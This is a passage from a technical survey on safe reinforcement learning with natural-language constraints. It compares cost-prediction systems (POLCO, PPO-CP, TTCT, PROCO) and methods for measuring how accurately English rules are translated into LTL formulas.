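For δ = 0.1, that means 16 pushes if p is 0.1, 161 if p is 0.01, and 1,609 if p is 0.001. The robot does not know p, so no fixed number of pushes is enough. A wrong guess also has the worst possible outcome, because a robot that keeps pushing the wrong door will eventually fall into the pond.

A time limit removes the problem. If episodes last 100 steps and p is 0.0001, pushing the wrong door leads to the pond in only about 1% of episodes, so a danger too rare for the agent to find during training doesn't make much difference. However, longer episodes require more training. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) notes that the number of samples an early PAC algorithm needs grows with episode length.

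The table compares the grass-and-water rule with G(request → F answer), the request-and-answer formula from the introduction.

| Situation | Grass-and-water rule | G(request → F answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring an endless run | Any violation shows at a definite step | No step can confirm or rule out a violation |
| Learning with a fixed episode length | PAC guarantee possible | PAC guarantee possible for the finite-trace version |
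| Learning with no time limit in an unknown environment | No PAC guarantee | No PAC guarantee |
| The same, but with a known minimum for the transition probabilities | PAC guarantee possible | PAC guarantee possible |
| Learning forever | Convergence possible | Convergence possible |

The last row is based on later work. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that an agent can learn any LTL objective in the limit if its rewards come from a machine with finite memory, and that rewards without memory are not enough in general. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives an algorithm that eventually produces only optimal policies for reaching a target, and explains that such algorithms extend to LTL. However, the 2021 result implies that no one can determine in advance how much training this will take without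 knowing more about the environment.

Practical systems have weaker guarantees than these. The convergence proof for ACQL assumes a finite number of states and unlimited training, but its experiments used neural networks and robots with continuous movement. For PPO-LTL, Zhang and colleagues prove that training settles near a point where small changes to the policy bring little improvement. Their bound includes error terms that do not shrink with more training, so it does not guarantee that the final policy will stay within its budget.

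## Predicting costs directly from the text

Every cost in the previous section came from a formula. A designer can instead have a program work out the cost directly from the sentence. Four systems, listed below in order of publication, do this in different ways. POLCO is the agent that Yang and colleagues built for HazardWorld. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed PPO-CP, where CP stands for "cost prediction". Dong and colleagues built the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT). *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced PROCO.

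| System | Input | Training data | Output | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLCO | The sentence and the agent's view of nearby tiles | Episodes of random movement | A map of forbidden tiles and a limit on visits | The simulator's true cost function |
| PPO-CP | The sentence and a written description of the current step | Pairs of rules | A cost of 0 or 1 | Labels stating whether two rules ban the same thing |
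| TTCT | The sentence and the episode so far | Random episodes, each paired with a sentence it violates | A cost of 1 for a violation and smaller costs for earlier steps | A program that writes the sentences from templates |
| PROCO | The sentence and an explanation of the agent's sensor readings | None for the language model, but recorded steps to check its code | A cost function in Python | Recorded steps already sorted into safe and unsafe |

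### HazardWorld's sentences and maps

Yang and colleagues chose the meaning of each rule before asking crowd workers to put it into words. They showed each worker a picture of the map, named a dangerous type of block and specified a maximum number of visits, a minimum distance or a trigger. The worker then wrote what to avoid, as if telling a friend. A student deleted entries that were off topic or unclear. This left 984 sentences for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot, each paired with a known cost function.

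The grid has 13 × 13 tiles, and the agent observes the 7 × 7 tiles around it. Stepping on a forbidden tile incurs a cost of 1. The robot moves among vases, pillars and moving cubes. It observes 109 numbers, including its position, speed and distances to nearby objects.

| | Grid, training | Grid, test | Robot, training | Robot, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 787 | 197 | 1,905 | 476 |
| Maps | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
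| Task | Collect a ball (worth 1), a box (2) and a key (3) | The same, but the key is worth −3 | Reach a goal | The same, with four more goals |

In the test phase, the agent learns a new task without receiving true costs, while obeying sentences that were not in its training set. But these sentences express the same rules as the training sentences, so a good score shows that the agent can handle new wording but is weak evidence that it can handle new kinds of rules.

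### POLCO: marking the forbidden tiles

POLCO consists of two neural networks. The first, the constraint interpreter, takes the sentence and the 7 × 7 view. It outputs the probability that each of the 49 tiles is forbidden, along with the number of visits the sentence allows. For rules about order, it also has a memory of earlier observations. Under the grass-and-water rule, a correct map of forbidden tiles is empty until the agent touches grass, and then marks every water tile in view.

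Training minimises two losses, which measure how wrong the outputs are:

L_map = −(1/49) Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

L_limit = (h − ĥ)²

In the first loss, y is 1 for a forbidden tile and 0 for any other, ŷ is the predicted probability that the tile is forbidden, and the sum runs over the 49 tiles. A forbidden tile adds about 0.1 to the sum if the interpreter assigns it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. In the second loss, h is the true limit and ĥ is the predicted limit.

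The second network, the policy, takes as input the view, the map and a running balance, which is the predicted cost so far minus the limit. After three moves onto lava under a limit of five, the balance on each lava tile is −2.

Yang and colleagues trained the interpreter first, on 5,000 episodes in which the agent moved at random. The true cost function supplied the correct maps and limits. An agent moving at random often breaks rules, so the episodes contained many examples of violations. This is harmless in a simulator, but a designer could not safely collect data this way with a real robot near hazards.

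Next, they trained the policy on the interpreter's predicted costs. Their algorithm first changes the policy to earn more reward, then moves it back to a nearby policy that stays within budget. When they trained both networks at once, the policy learned from the interpreter's inaccurate early maps.

Yang and colleagues compared POLCO with a random agent and two versions of Constraint-Fusion, the model that feeds the sentence straight into the policy. One version was trained with costs and the other on reward alone. On new tasks in the grid, POLCO earned more reward than all three and exceeded its limits by less, for every kind of rule. With the robot, it did better in most cases. They report up to 11 times the reward and up to 1.8 times fewer violations, but say that the absolute scores leave a lot of room for improvement.

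Part of POLCO's advantage may come from its labels. Its interpreter learned from maps that correctly labeled every tile in view, while Constraint-Fusion had no such maps. The comparison therefore does not show how much the two-part design contributes by itself.

The separate map lets POLCO combine several rules without further training. Given one sentence about lava and another about grass, it adds the two maps together. In the grid tests with multiple rules, POLCO again earned more reward and had fewer violations than Constraint-Fusion.

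### PPO-CP: comparing the rule with a description

POLCO needs the true cost function to train its interpreter. Lou and colleagues wanted to avoid true costs at every stage, so they relied on language models that other developers had already trained. PPO-CP computes the cost of a step as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 condenses the rule. It might reduce a long warning about melting shoes to "do not touch lava".
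2. A program with fixed templates turns the agent's observation and action into a sentence, such as "the agent is on lava".
3. A small language model from the BERT family computes an embedding of each text.
4. If the cosine similarity of the two embeddings exceeds a threshold, the cost is 1. Otherwise, it is 0.

The threshold was 0.4 in a version of the HazardWorld grid and 0.55 in a robot simulator. The costs then go into PPO with the Lagrangian update described in the previous section.

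Lou and colleagues also fine-tuned the embedding model on pairs of condensed rules. For each pair, the loss is

½ (Y − cosine similarity)²

where Y is 1 if the two rules ban the same thing and 0 if they do not. Suppose two rules have a similarity of 0.7. If both ban lava, the loss is 0.045. If one bans lava and the other water, it is 0.245, so training pushes their embeddings apart. Ten rounds of 128 pairs were enough.

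Lou and colleagues describe the method as not needing ground-truth costs. But it still depends on someone specifying what the rules mean, through the value of Y for each pair. The template program also has to identify the terrain correctly, so it acts as a labelling function.

#### How accurate the predictions were

On maps with randomly scattered hazards, PPO-CP's predictions had a precision of 89.8% and a recall of 98.0%, or 2 misses and about 11 false alarms for every 100 real violations. Without fine-tuning, precision was 87.4% and recall was 86.6%, or about 13 misses and 12 false alarms. The main benefit of fine-tuning was therefore fewer missed violations.

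Lou and colleagues tested the condensing step on a map covered in lava except for one winding path. When GPT-3.5 condensed the rules, the agent averaged 3.2 violations per episode. When the embedding model received the original sentences instead, the average rose to 6.8, while the reward stayed about the same.

They also tried asking a language model directly whether the described step violated the rule. GPT-3.5 gave the worst results of all the versions. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations, and the agent learned a reasonably safe policy, but PPO-CP still did better. Both models are old, and a current one would probably judge such simple cases more reliably.

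All of these results come from a narrow set of rules. Each environment had 20 sentences, and each sentence told the agent to avoid one kind of terrain or object.

#### What similarity can miss

Similar embeddings indicate that two texts are about the same thing, but not whether one describes a violation of the other. The problems below follow from how the method works, and the scores above do not measure them.

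One is the difference between being near a hazard and touching it. As a simplified example, suppose an embedding has three numbers, which reflect how much a text concerns lava, grass and physical contact.

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: "do not touch lava" | (3, 0, 1) | – |
| "The agent is touching lava" | (3, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| "The agent is near lava" | (3, 0, 0) | 0.95 |
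| "The agent is touching grass" | (0, 3, 1) | 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.4 separates lava from grass but also assigns a cost when the agent is only near lava. A threshold of 0.97 would correct this, but if the rule were worded differently, real violations could score below the threshold and be missed. Fine-tuning may not help if every lava rule in the training pairs bans contact, because the model would have no examples from which to learn the difference between touching lava and being near it.

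Lou and colleagues give some indirect support for this. On some tasks, PPO-CP committed fewer violations than agents trained on true costs. They suggest that the predictor may have treated risky but permitted moves, such as walking along the edge of a cliff, as violations, making the policy more cautious.

Negation could cause worse errors. PPO-CP works only if the embedding of "do not touch lava" is close to that of "the agent is touching lava", so the word "not" must have little effect on the embedding. But then "you may touch lava" would also be close to that description, and the agent would incur a cost for something the sentence allows. "Walk only on grass" is even harder because it mentions no other terrain, so the method could penalise the agent on grass and not on lava. The condensing step may prevent some of these errors by rewriting the rule as a list of banned things.

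PPO-CP also compares the rule with one step at a time, so it cannot apply the grass-and-water rule unless the description includes the agent's history.

### TTCT: matching whole episodes to rules

Dong and colleagues address the memory problem by comparing the sentence with everything the agent has done so far. One network turns the first t steps of an episode into an embedding Hₜ, and BERT turns the sentence into an embedding L. Their similarity is

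sₜ = exp(α) × cosine similarity of Hₜ and L

where α is a scale that the system learns. When sₜ reaches a threshold β, TTCT reports a violation.

The training data came from random episodes in the HazardWorld grid and a robot simulator. A template program examined each episode and wrote sentences describing rules that the agent broke. Each training episode ended at the step T where the violation occurred.

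#### The matching losses

TTCT learns by sorting out which episodes go with which sentences. For a batch of N sentences, it converts the similarities between an episode τ and each sentence yᵢ into probabilities:

p(yᵢ | τ) = exp(s(τ, yᵢ)) / [exp(s(τ, y₁)) + … + exp(s(τ, y_N))]

If there are two sentences with similarities of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. TTCT does the same in the other direction, from a sentence to the episodes. The matching loss is

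L_match = ½ [KL(p_sentences, q_sentences) + KL(p_episodes, q_episodes)]

The distributions p are the predictions, and q are the targets computed from the true matches. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are equal. The targets allow several matches because one episode can break several rules. An agent that steps on lava after water violates both "do not touch lava" and "after stepping on water, do not touch lava".

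A second loss teaches TTCT when the violation happened. It converts the similarities at steps 1 to T into probabilities p₁ to p_T and penalises any weight on the wrong steps:

L_time = −(1/T) [log(1 − p₁) + … + log(1 − p_T₋₁) + log p_T]

An episode of grass, plain ground, water breaks the grass-and-water rule at step 3. Predicted violation probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the three steps give a loss of 0.23, while 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.92 because most of the weight is on the plain tile.

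#### Spreading the cost over earlier steps

To warn the agent before it breaks the rule, TTCT assigns a smaller cost ĉₜ to each earlier step. One small network predicts these costs from the episode and the sentence, and another predicts a total Ĉ, between 0 and 1, from the sentence alone. The third loss makes the two agree:

L_cost = (ĉ₁ + … + ĉ_T₋₁ − Ĉ)²

The loss compares two predictions, neither of which is known to be correct. Whether the step costs reflect real danger depends on what the embeddings already contain.

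Dong and colleagues show three examples in which the costs look sensible. Given the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", TTCT does not treat the agent's first step onto grass as a violation. It assigns a relatively high cost when the agent touches lava, then small, rising costs as it approaches grass again. With a limit of eight lava steps, the eighth gets the highest cost of any step before the violation.

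Each step's predicted cost is slightly above zero, so an agent that never breaks its rule still builds up some cost. The predicted total is therefore not a violation rate, and the designer should check the budget against violations alone.

The table shows results with and without the step costs for three learning algorithms. The violation columns give the share of episodes in which the agent broke its rule.

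| Environment and algorithm | Violations with step costs | Violations without | Reward with step costs | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 28% | 56% | 2.70 | 2.57 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 28% | 52% | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 48% | 43% | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 19% | 35% | 0.23 | −0.62 |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 11% | 29% | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 10% | 23% | 0.02 | −0.63 |

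Agents trained with ordinary PPO, which does not use the rules, violated them in 88% of grid episodes and 32% of robot episodes. The step costs reduced violations in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the agent with step costs broke its rule slightly more often but earned almost twice the reward.

#### Accuracy and transfer

TTCT's violation predictions were 98% accurate, with a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 80.8%. These figures imply that violations made up only about 6% to 10% of the test pairs, so recall and precision are more informative than accuracy.

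Two features of the test may inflate the scores. Dong and colleagues chose the threshold β from the best point on the same curve they used to evaluate the predictor. They also split the data by pairs of episode and sentence, so the same rule could appear in both the training and test sets with different episodes. The test therefore measures how well TTCT recognises violations in new episodes, but is weaker evidence of how well it handles new wording.

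The transfer test applied the version of TTCT trained on the HazardWorld grid, without changes, to LavaWall, where a wall of lava with one gap separates the agent from its reward. Agents trained on the predicted costs had a low violation rate, similar to that of agents trained on true costs. This shows that TTCT can handle a new layout, but because lava was already one of the hazards in the training grid, it doesn't show whether TTCT can recognise a hazard it has never encountered.

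The template program limits what TTCT can learn, because the program can't write a rule that an episode violates unless it can already detect that violation. Dong and colleagues don't use a hand-written cost function while the agent trains, but preparing the data requires the same kind of knowledge.

### PROCO: cost code written by a language model

Xue and colleagues work on offline learning, in which the agent learns from recordings without practising in the environment. These recordings often contain few violations or none. If an operator stops a robot just before each collision, for example, the data will contain no crashes. It will still include states in which the robot is moving too fast to stop in time, and a learner may treat those states as safe. Predictors like POLCO's or TTCT's would have no examples of violations to learn from.

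PROCO fills this gap with a language model's general knowledge. Outside reinforcement learning, *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng et al., 2025) similarly uses a language model to define the safe states for a lane-keeping controller.

#### The prompt and the feedback loop

The prompt describes the model as an expert Python coder and contains instructions to write a function called get_cost, which returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 for a safe one. It includes the safety rule, an explanation of every number in the observation, and an instruction to be "a little more conservative" than the rule and count situations close to a violation as unsafe.

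A program then tests the function on recorded data. The function must flag every one of up to 100 unsafe steps, and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If it fails, the program sends the result to the language model to get a new version, up to ten queries. If no version passes, PROCO uses the one that came closest.

In one task, a robot has to push a box. Under the rule, it is unsafe to be within 0.3 metres of a hazard or to touch a pillar. The robot's sensors report a distance of d metres as (3 − d)/3, so OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, had to convert between metres and sensor readings. It needed three attempts.

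| Attempt | Unsafe distance from a hazard | Unsafe distance from a pillar | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | Flags 2% of safe steps: be more conservative |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | Flags 40% of safe steps: too conservative |
| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Final version |

The final function is a deliberate translation error because it forbids a robot from being 0.4 metres from a hazard, which the rule allows. Errors in this direction restrict the agent more than necessary but do not let it break the intended rule.

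The margin can also compensate for poor measurements. In a walking task, the robot must not exceed a speed of 2.3415, but its observation contains only the speed at the end of each step, and it may have moved faster partway through. The code caught 98 of the 100 unsafe steps with a 5% margin and 99 with a 10% margin. The final version used 15% and flagged any speed of about 1.99 or more.

#### From code to policy

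PROCO next learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. It simulates one step ahead from recorded states, with some random variation in the actions, then applies the cost code to the outcomes and keeps the steps that end in an unsafe state. An existing offline algorithm uses these examples to learn which states make a violation unavoidable.

The safety margin also helps because simulations become less accurate the further ahead they run. The margin widens the unsafe zone, which brings it closer to the recorded states, so a short simulation is enough to reach it.

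Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three offline algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated tasks. They removed all violations from the training recordings and kept 100 unsafe steps per task to check the code.

| Algorithm | Cost score without → with PROCO | Tasks rated safe | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
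| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

The paper describes the safety gains as "over 400%", which appears to be the drop in the cost score multiplied by 100. In relative terms, the cost score fell by 94%, 86% and 79%. These are large improvements, but each algorithm also lost at least half of its reward. A task counts as safe if its cost score is 1 or less, so a "safe" task can still involve violations.

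Further tests with FISOR show how much each part of the prompt and the feedback contributed.

| Version | Cost score | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Full PROCO | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No instruction to be conservative | 1.51 | 0.17 |
| No feedback on the code | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| At most one round of feedback | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| At most five rounds of feedback | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| No "expert Python coder" in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 |

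The instruction to be conservative more than halved the cost score but reduced reward only slightly, so most of PROCO's loss of reward must have another cause. Among the language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as o4-mini, with a cost score of 0.61, while DeepSeek R1 did worse, at 0.97.

#### What the checks can and cannot catch

The feedback loop needs steps already labelled as safe or unsafe. In these experiments, the simulator provided the labels. For a real robot, a person would have to find or stage some unsafe examples, although 100 is far fewer than a learned predictor needs.

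A test on 100 examples can also miss errors, especially if the sample does not cover every part of the rule. In the box-pushing task, if all the unsafe examples involved hazards, the test would miss a mistake in the code for pillars.

Xue and colleagues point out that the code can use only information in the agent's observation, and that PROCO does not work with camera images. The function also receives a single observation, with no record of earlier steps. It can enforce a distance or speed limit, but for the grass-and-water rule, the designer would have to add "has touched grass" to the observation.

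## Measuring translation accuracy

The accuracy scores in the earlier sections depend on how researchers decide whether a formula is right. Usually they compare it with a reference formula that someone has written or approved for the same sentence. The table applies four common measures to five possible translations of the grass-and-water rule, whose reference formula is G(grass → G ¬water). To pass the trace test, a translation must accept the trace (grass, plain, goal) and reject the trace (grass, water, goal).

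| Translation | Valid syntax | Exact match | Right on both traces | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(grass → G ¬water | No | No | – | – |
| G(grass → F ¬water) | Yes | No | No | No |
| G(grass → ¬X water) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| G ¬water | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ¬F(grass ∧ F water) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the last translation is correct. The syntax check accepts three wrong formulas, the trace test accepts two, and exact match rejects the correct one.

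### Syntax and exact match

Valid syntax ensures only that a program can read the formula. Andresel and colleagues found with LTLGuard that many valid formulas express the wrong rule.

Exact match compares the two formulas symbol by symbol. The table's last formula forbids the agent from being on grass and then, at that step or later, on water. This is the same rule in different symbols, so exact match gives it no credit. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses exact match on three academic benchmarks, on the grounds that their formulas are short and regular. That is reasonable if the translator has learned the benchmark's style, but a general-purpose language model may write correct formulas in another style.

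The same paper also reports BLEU, a score from machine translation that gives partial credit for overlapping text. BLEU can rank a wrong formula above a correct one. Counting brackets, the wrong formula G(grass → F ¬water) shares seven of its eight symbols with the reference, while the correct formula ¬F(grass ∧ F water) shares only five.

### Sample traces

A trace test checks a formula's behavior regardless of how the formula is written, but it covers only the traces someone has chosen. In the table, G(grass → ¬X water) passes because the agent in the violating trace enters the water immediately after the grass. The formula would wrongly accept the trace grass, plain, water. G ¬water passes because neither trace has water before grass, but it would wrongly reject the trace water, grass, goal. Adding these two traces would expose both errors, but for any finite set of traces, some incorrect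 formula classifies them all correctly.

A test of a translated prohibition needs to include traces that violate the prohibition. If a translator turns "never step on water" into G ¬lava, any trace without lava satisfies the formula, so a test with only safe traces would probably not reveal the mistake.

### Logical equivalence

Equivalence covers every possible trace. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) defines a translator's success rate as the share of sentences for which its formula is equivalent to the reference. Like Schön and colleagues, it uses the open-source tool Spot. As Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas* explains, the tool compares a translation f with a reference g as follows:

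1. It builds automata for f, g and their negations, ¬f and ¬g.
2. It combines the automata for f and ¬g into one that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy f but violate g.
3. It does the same for g and ¬f.
4. If neither combined automaton accepts any trace, the formulas are equivalent.

There are infinitely many traces, but each automaton has finitely many states, so Spot can check whether an automaton accepts any trace by searching for a path to an accepting loop. This method works even when the formulas look quite different. For instance, Spot can show that (a U b) U a is equivalent to b U a.

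Checking each direction separately also shows what kind of mistake the translator made. If f is G(grass → ¬X water), step 2 finds traces that satisfy f but violate the reference, such as grass, plain, water. Step 3 finds no traces that satisfy the reference but violate f. The translation is too loose, because it permits everything the rule permits and some of what the rule forbids. For G ¬water, the results are reversed, so that translation is too strict.

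Spot can't check a formula against an English sentence, so its result is reliable only if the reference formula is correct. One of the formulas that Cosler and colleagues present as correct uses strong until where the sentence calls for weak until. If a benchmark used that formula as the reference, a translator that correctly chose weak until would be marked wrong. Andresel and colleagues also found a sentence in the nl2spec test set so garbled that they could not work out its meaning even with the reference formula.

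The two formulas must also use the same propositions. If the translator writes "lake" where the reference has "water", Spot treats the names as unrelated. Spot also has no information about which propositions can be true together. On infinite traces, Lang2LTL's version of the rule, G(grass → X G ¬water), matches the reference only if the agent is never on grass and water at once. If the designer states this condition by adding G ¬(grass ∧ water) to both formulas, Spot will find them equivalent. That result doesn't cover episodes that end, where the X causes the problem described earlier.

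### VLTL-Bench: adding the names of real things

Many benchmarks test only lifted formulas, so a translator can score well without linking any phrase to the environment. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, introduced VLTL-Bench to test that link too. It has three scenarios, each with about 7,300 to 7,500 entries:

- **Search and rescue:** a robot delivers aid, communicates with people and avoids threats.
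- **Traffic light:** a system changes lights and records or photographs traffic.
- **Warehouse:** a robot searches for items, picks them up and delivers them.

Each entry contains an English sentence and its formula, both with and without placeholders, plus one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. The researchers began with the 36 sentence-formula pairs from nl2spec and wrote seven more. They turned these into templates and filled them with actions and objects from each scenario. They then used GPT-4o to remove sentences that made no sense.

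The warehouse scenario is hard to translate because its sentences often don't use an object's official name. In one entry, the translator has to link "long chair" to `bench` and "glass for alcoholic beverage" to `wine_glass`.

The benchmark scores four abilities separately:

| Ability | What the translator has to do | Best scores across the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Find the phrases that stand for propositions | 93.1–96.6% |
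| Translation | Turn a sentence with placeholders into a formula | 100% |
| Grounding | Link every phrase in a sentence to the right condition | 13.0–68.6% |
| Verification | Give the right verdict on both traces | 46.2–60.8% |

The lifting score measures how much the phrases overlap with the correct ones. For lifting and grounding, the researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which were small or old models even in 2025. For translation, they tested nl2spec, NL2TL and NL2LTL, a 2023 tool that prompts a language model with formula templates.

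They then combined the best components into complete systems. The table shows each system's accuracy on lifted sentences, then its accuracy when it also had to find and ground the propositions.

| System | Search and rescue | Traffic light | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL | 100.0% → 54.4% | 100.0% → 60.1% | 100.0% → 46.2% |
| nl2spec | 89.1% → 34.8% | 91.6% → 33.6% | 88.4% → 29.6% |
| NL2LTL | 41.6% → 35.4% | 40.0% → 38.4% | 37.4% → 26.2% |

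NL2TL lost 40 to 54 percentage points of accuracy, and nl2spec lost 54 to 59. Lifting errors account for some of the loss, but grounding was clearly the weakest step. NL2TL's perfect scores on lifted sentences are also less impressive than they look, because the benchmark's training and test sentences all come from the same 43 templates.

#### Why the complete systems may score too high

The scores are not quite consistent. A formula can be equivalent to the reference only if all its propositions are right. In the warehouse scenario, the best grounding method got all the propositions right in only 13.0% of sentences, yet NL2TL's complete system scored 46.2%.

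The scores for complete systems may come from checking formulas against the two traces, a test that a wrong formula can pass. Eight of the nine scores equal the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on both traces, and the ninth differs by 0.7 points.

A formula can classify both a satisfying and a violating trace correctly even if one of its propositions is wrong. For example, one warehouse sentence requires that at every moment the robot is delivering a bench, waiting, or searching for a wine glass. Suppose the translator replaces the wine glass with a cup. The formula still correctly accepts the satisfying trace if the robot waits throughout it. It also correctly rejects the violating trace if, at some step, the robot is doing none of the three activities and is not searching for a cup either.

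In the trace results, NL2TL's formulas accepted the violating trace in 20.6% of search-and-rescue entries, 19.4% of traffic-light entries and 25.2% of warehouse entries, even with the better of two grounding prompts. For a safety rule, these figures are more informative than overall accuracy because a monitor using those formulas would have missed the violations.

#### Later results on the same benchmark

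Much of the fall in accuracy was avoidable. In *GinSign*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose from a list of the system's actions and objects. The model first picks an action, such as "deliver", then considers only objects and places of a type that fits that action. The complete system produced fully correct formulas for 93.4% of search-and-rescue entries, 98.3% of traffic-light entries and 95.0% of warehouse entries.

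GinSign was less reliable with names it had not seen in training. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94.2% in the main test to 66.7% for new warehouse objects and places. When the researchers left search and rescue out of the training data, its F1 score for choosing that scenario's actions was at most 55.4%. A designer who adds a new hazard to the environment should test the grounding again.

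In these tests, grounding means choosing a name from a list. It doesn't involve a camera or sensor, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the labelling function works.

### NeuroNL2LTL: valid, plausible and wrong

*NeuroNL2LTL*, published in May 2026, shows how much automatic checks can miss. Its translator first writes the requirement in a restricted form of English, with phrases such as "always" and "in the next state". A program then converts this text into LTL, and Spot checks that the formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it, and non-trivial, meaning that at least one trace also violates it. The formula G grass ∧ F ¬grass is unsatisfiable because no trace can satisfy both parts, while water ∨ ¬water is trivial because every trace satisfies it.

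If a formula fails the checks, the system tries to repair it. Training rewarded the translator for output that passed and penalized it for output that needed repairs. Without this stage, the share of correct formulas fell from 27.8% to 18.2%.

The test data came from a collection of 218,871 requirements in 13 fields, including aerospace, robotics and medical devices. The results were:

- 93.7% of outputs had valid syntax.
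- 86.2% also passed the checks for satisfiability and non-triviality.
- 27.8% were equivalent to the reference.

If all the correct formulas passed the checks, then 86.2 − 27.8 = 58.4% of outputs passed every automatic check but were wrong, which is about two-thirds of the formulas that passed. The paper's error breakdown gives a lower figure. It classifies 71.6% of the wrong outputs as satisfiable and non-trivial, or 0.716 × 72.2 = 51.7% of all outputs. The paper does not explain the difference, but by either figure, most formulas that passed were wrong.

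The researchers examined 100 of these errors by hand. In 41%, an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, as when (p U q) → r replaced p U (q → r). Another 28% came from confusing similar operators, such as U and W. Wrong, missing or invented propositions accounted for 17%. All of these errors can change what a safety rule forbids, even when the formula looks sensible.

#### Comparing scores across papers

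*NeuroNL2LTL* reports a score of 2.1% for Lang2LTL, while Liu and colleagues reported 81.83%, but the two tests were very different. Liu and colleagues used navigation commands built from the kinds of formulas their system had learned, with landmarks from a map. The *NeuroNL2LTL* test used technical requirements with more deeply nested formulas and supplied a written definition for each proposition. Lang2LTL was not designed for such input, as the paper acknowledges. On VLTL-Bench, Lang2LTL scored 100% on lifted sentences and between 38.8% and 73.6% with grounding.

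| Test of Lang2LTL | Score |
|---|---|
| VLTL-Bench, lifted sentences | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues' city commands | 81.83% |
| VLTL-Bench with grounding | 38.8–73.6% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL*'s technical requirements | 2.1% |

A translator's accuracy is meaningful only for the kind of sentence tested and the measure used. NeuroNL2LTL had an advantage over Lang2LTL because it trained on about 180,000 examples from the same collection as the test.

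The general-purpose language models in the comparison were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, scoring 15.4% when given five examples. These results are weak evidence of how current models would do on the same requirements.

### People and language models as judges

An equivalence checker can be too rigid, because real requirements often allow several correct translations. Newcomb and Ochoa therefore used their reference formulas only as guides and judged each output by hand. They also measured how consistently a model gave the same answer. For five attempts at a requirement, the score is the fraction of the ten possible pairs of answers that agree. If three attempts give one formula and two give another, four pairs agree and the score is 0.4. Consistency is easy to measure without a reference formula, but a model that makes the same mistake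 five times gets a perfect score.

Checking by hand whether two formulas mean the same thing is slow, so some researchers use a language model to do it. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, tested how reliable these judgments are. They used formulas in ATL*, which extends LTL with statements about what agents can guarantee. For example, ⟨⟨Rover⟩⟩ G ¬hazard means that the rover has a strategy that keeps it out of the hazard whatever other agents do.

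Language-model judges were used rather than a formal check because translators often picked different names for the same proposition, such as "patient_discharged" instead of "discharged". A formal checker would treat these as different facts.

Six language models judged the translations, and two experts independently labelled a sample of 599. The experts agreed on 99.5% of them and settled all but one of their disagreements. The table compares each model's judgments with the remaining 598 labels. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

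| Judge | Agreement with experts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.16 |

The sample included extra cases on which the judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher. Still, the choice of judge can change a score considerably. With examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4's translations scored 85.6% when Llama judged them and 63.4% when GPT-5.4 did.

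GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 did badly mainly because they rejected harmless name changes, which their prompts had instructed them to accept. Both models rejected 1,167 translations that Llama accepted. Experts had labelled 186 of these, judging 160 correct and 26 wrong. When a person is deciding whether to use a safety rule, accepting a wrong translation is more dangerous than rejecting a correct one, but the agreement score weights both errors equally.

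Accepting new names can also hide a practical problem. A judge may be right that "patient_discharged" means the same as "discharged", but if the labelling function provides only "discharged", the formula won't work until someone maps one name to the other.

Exact match would have been a poor substitute for a judge. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 21.3% on exact match but 69.4% with Llama as judge. The judges may rank differently on LTL, where formulas are simpler, so a designer should check any judge against a sample of expert labels from the same task.

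### Prohibitions and harmful errors

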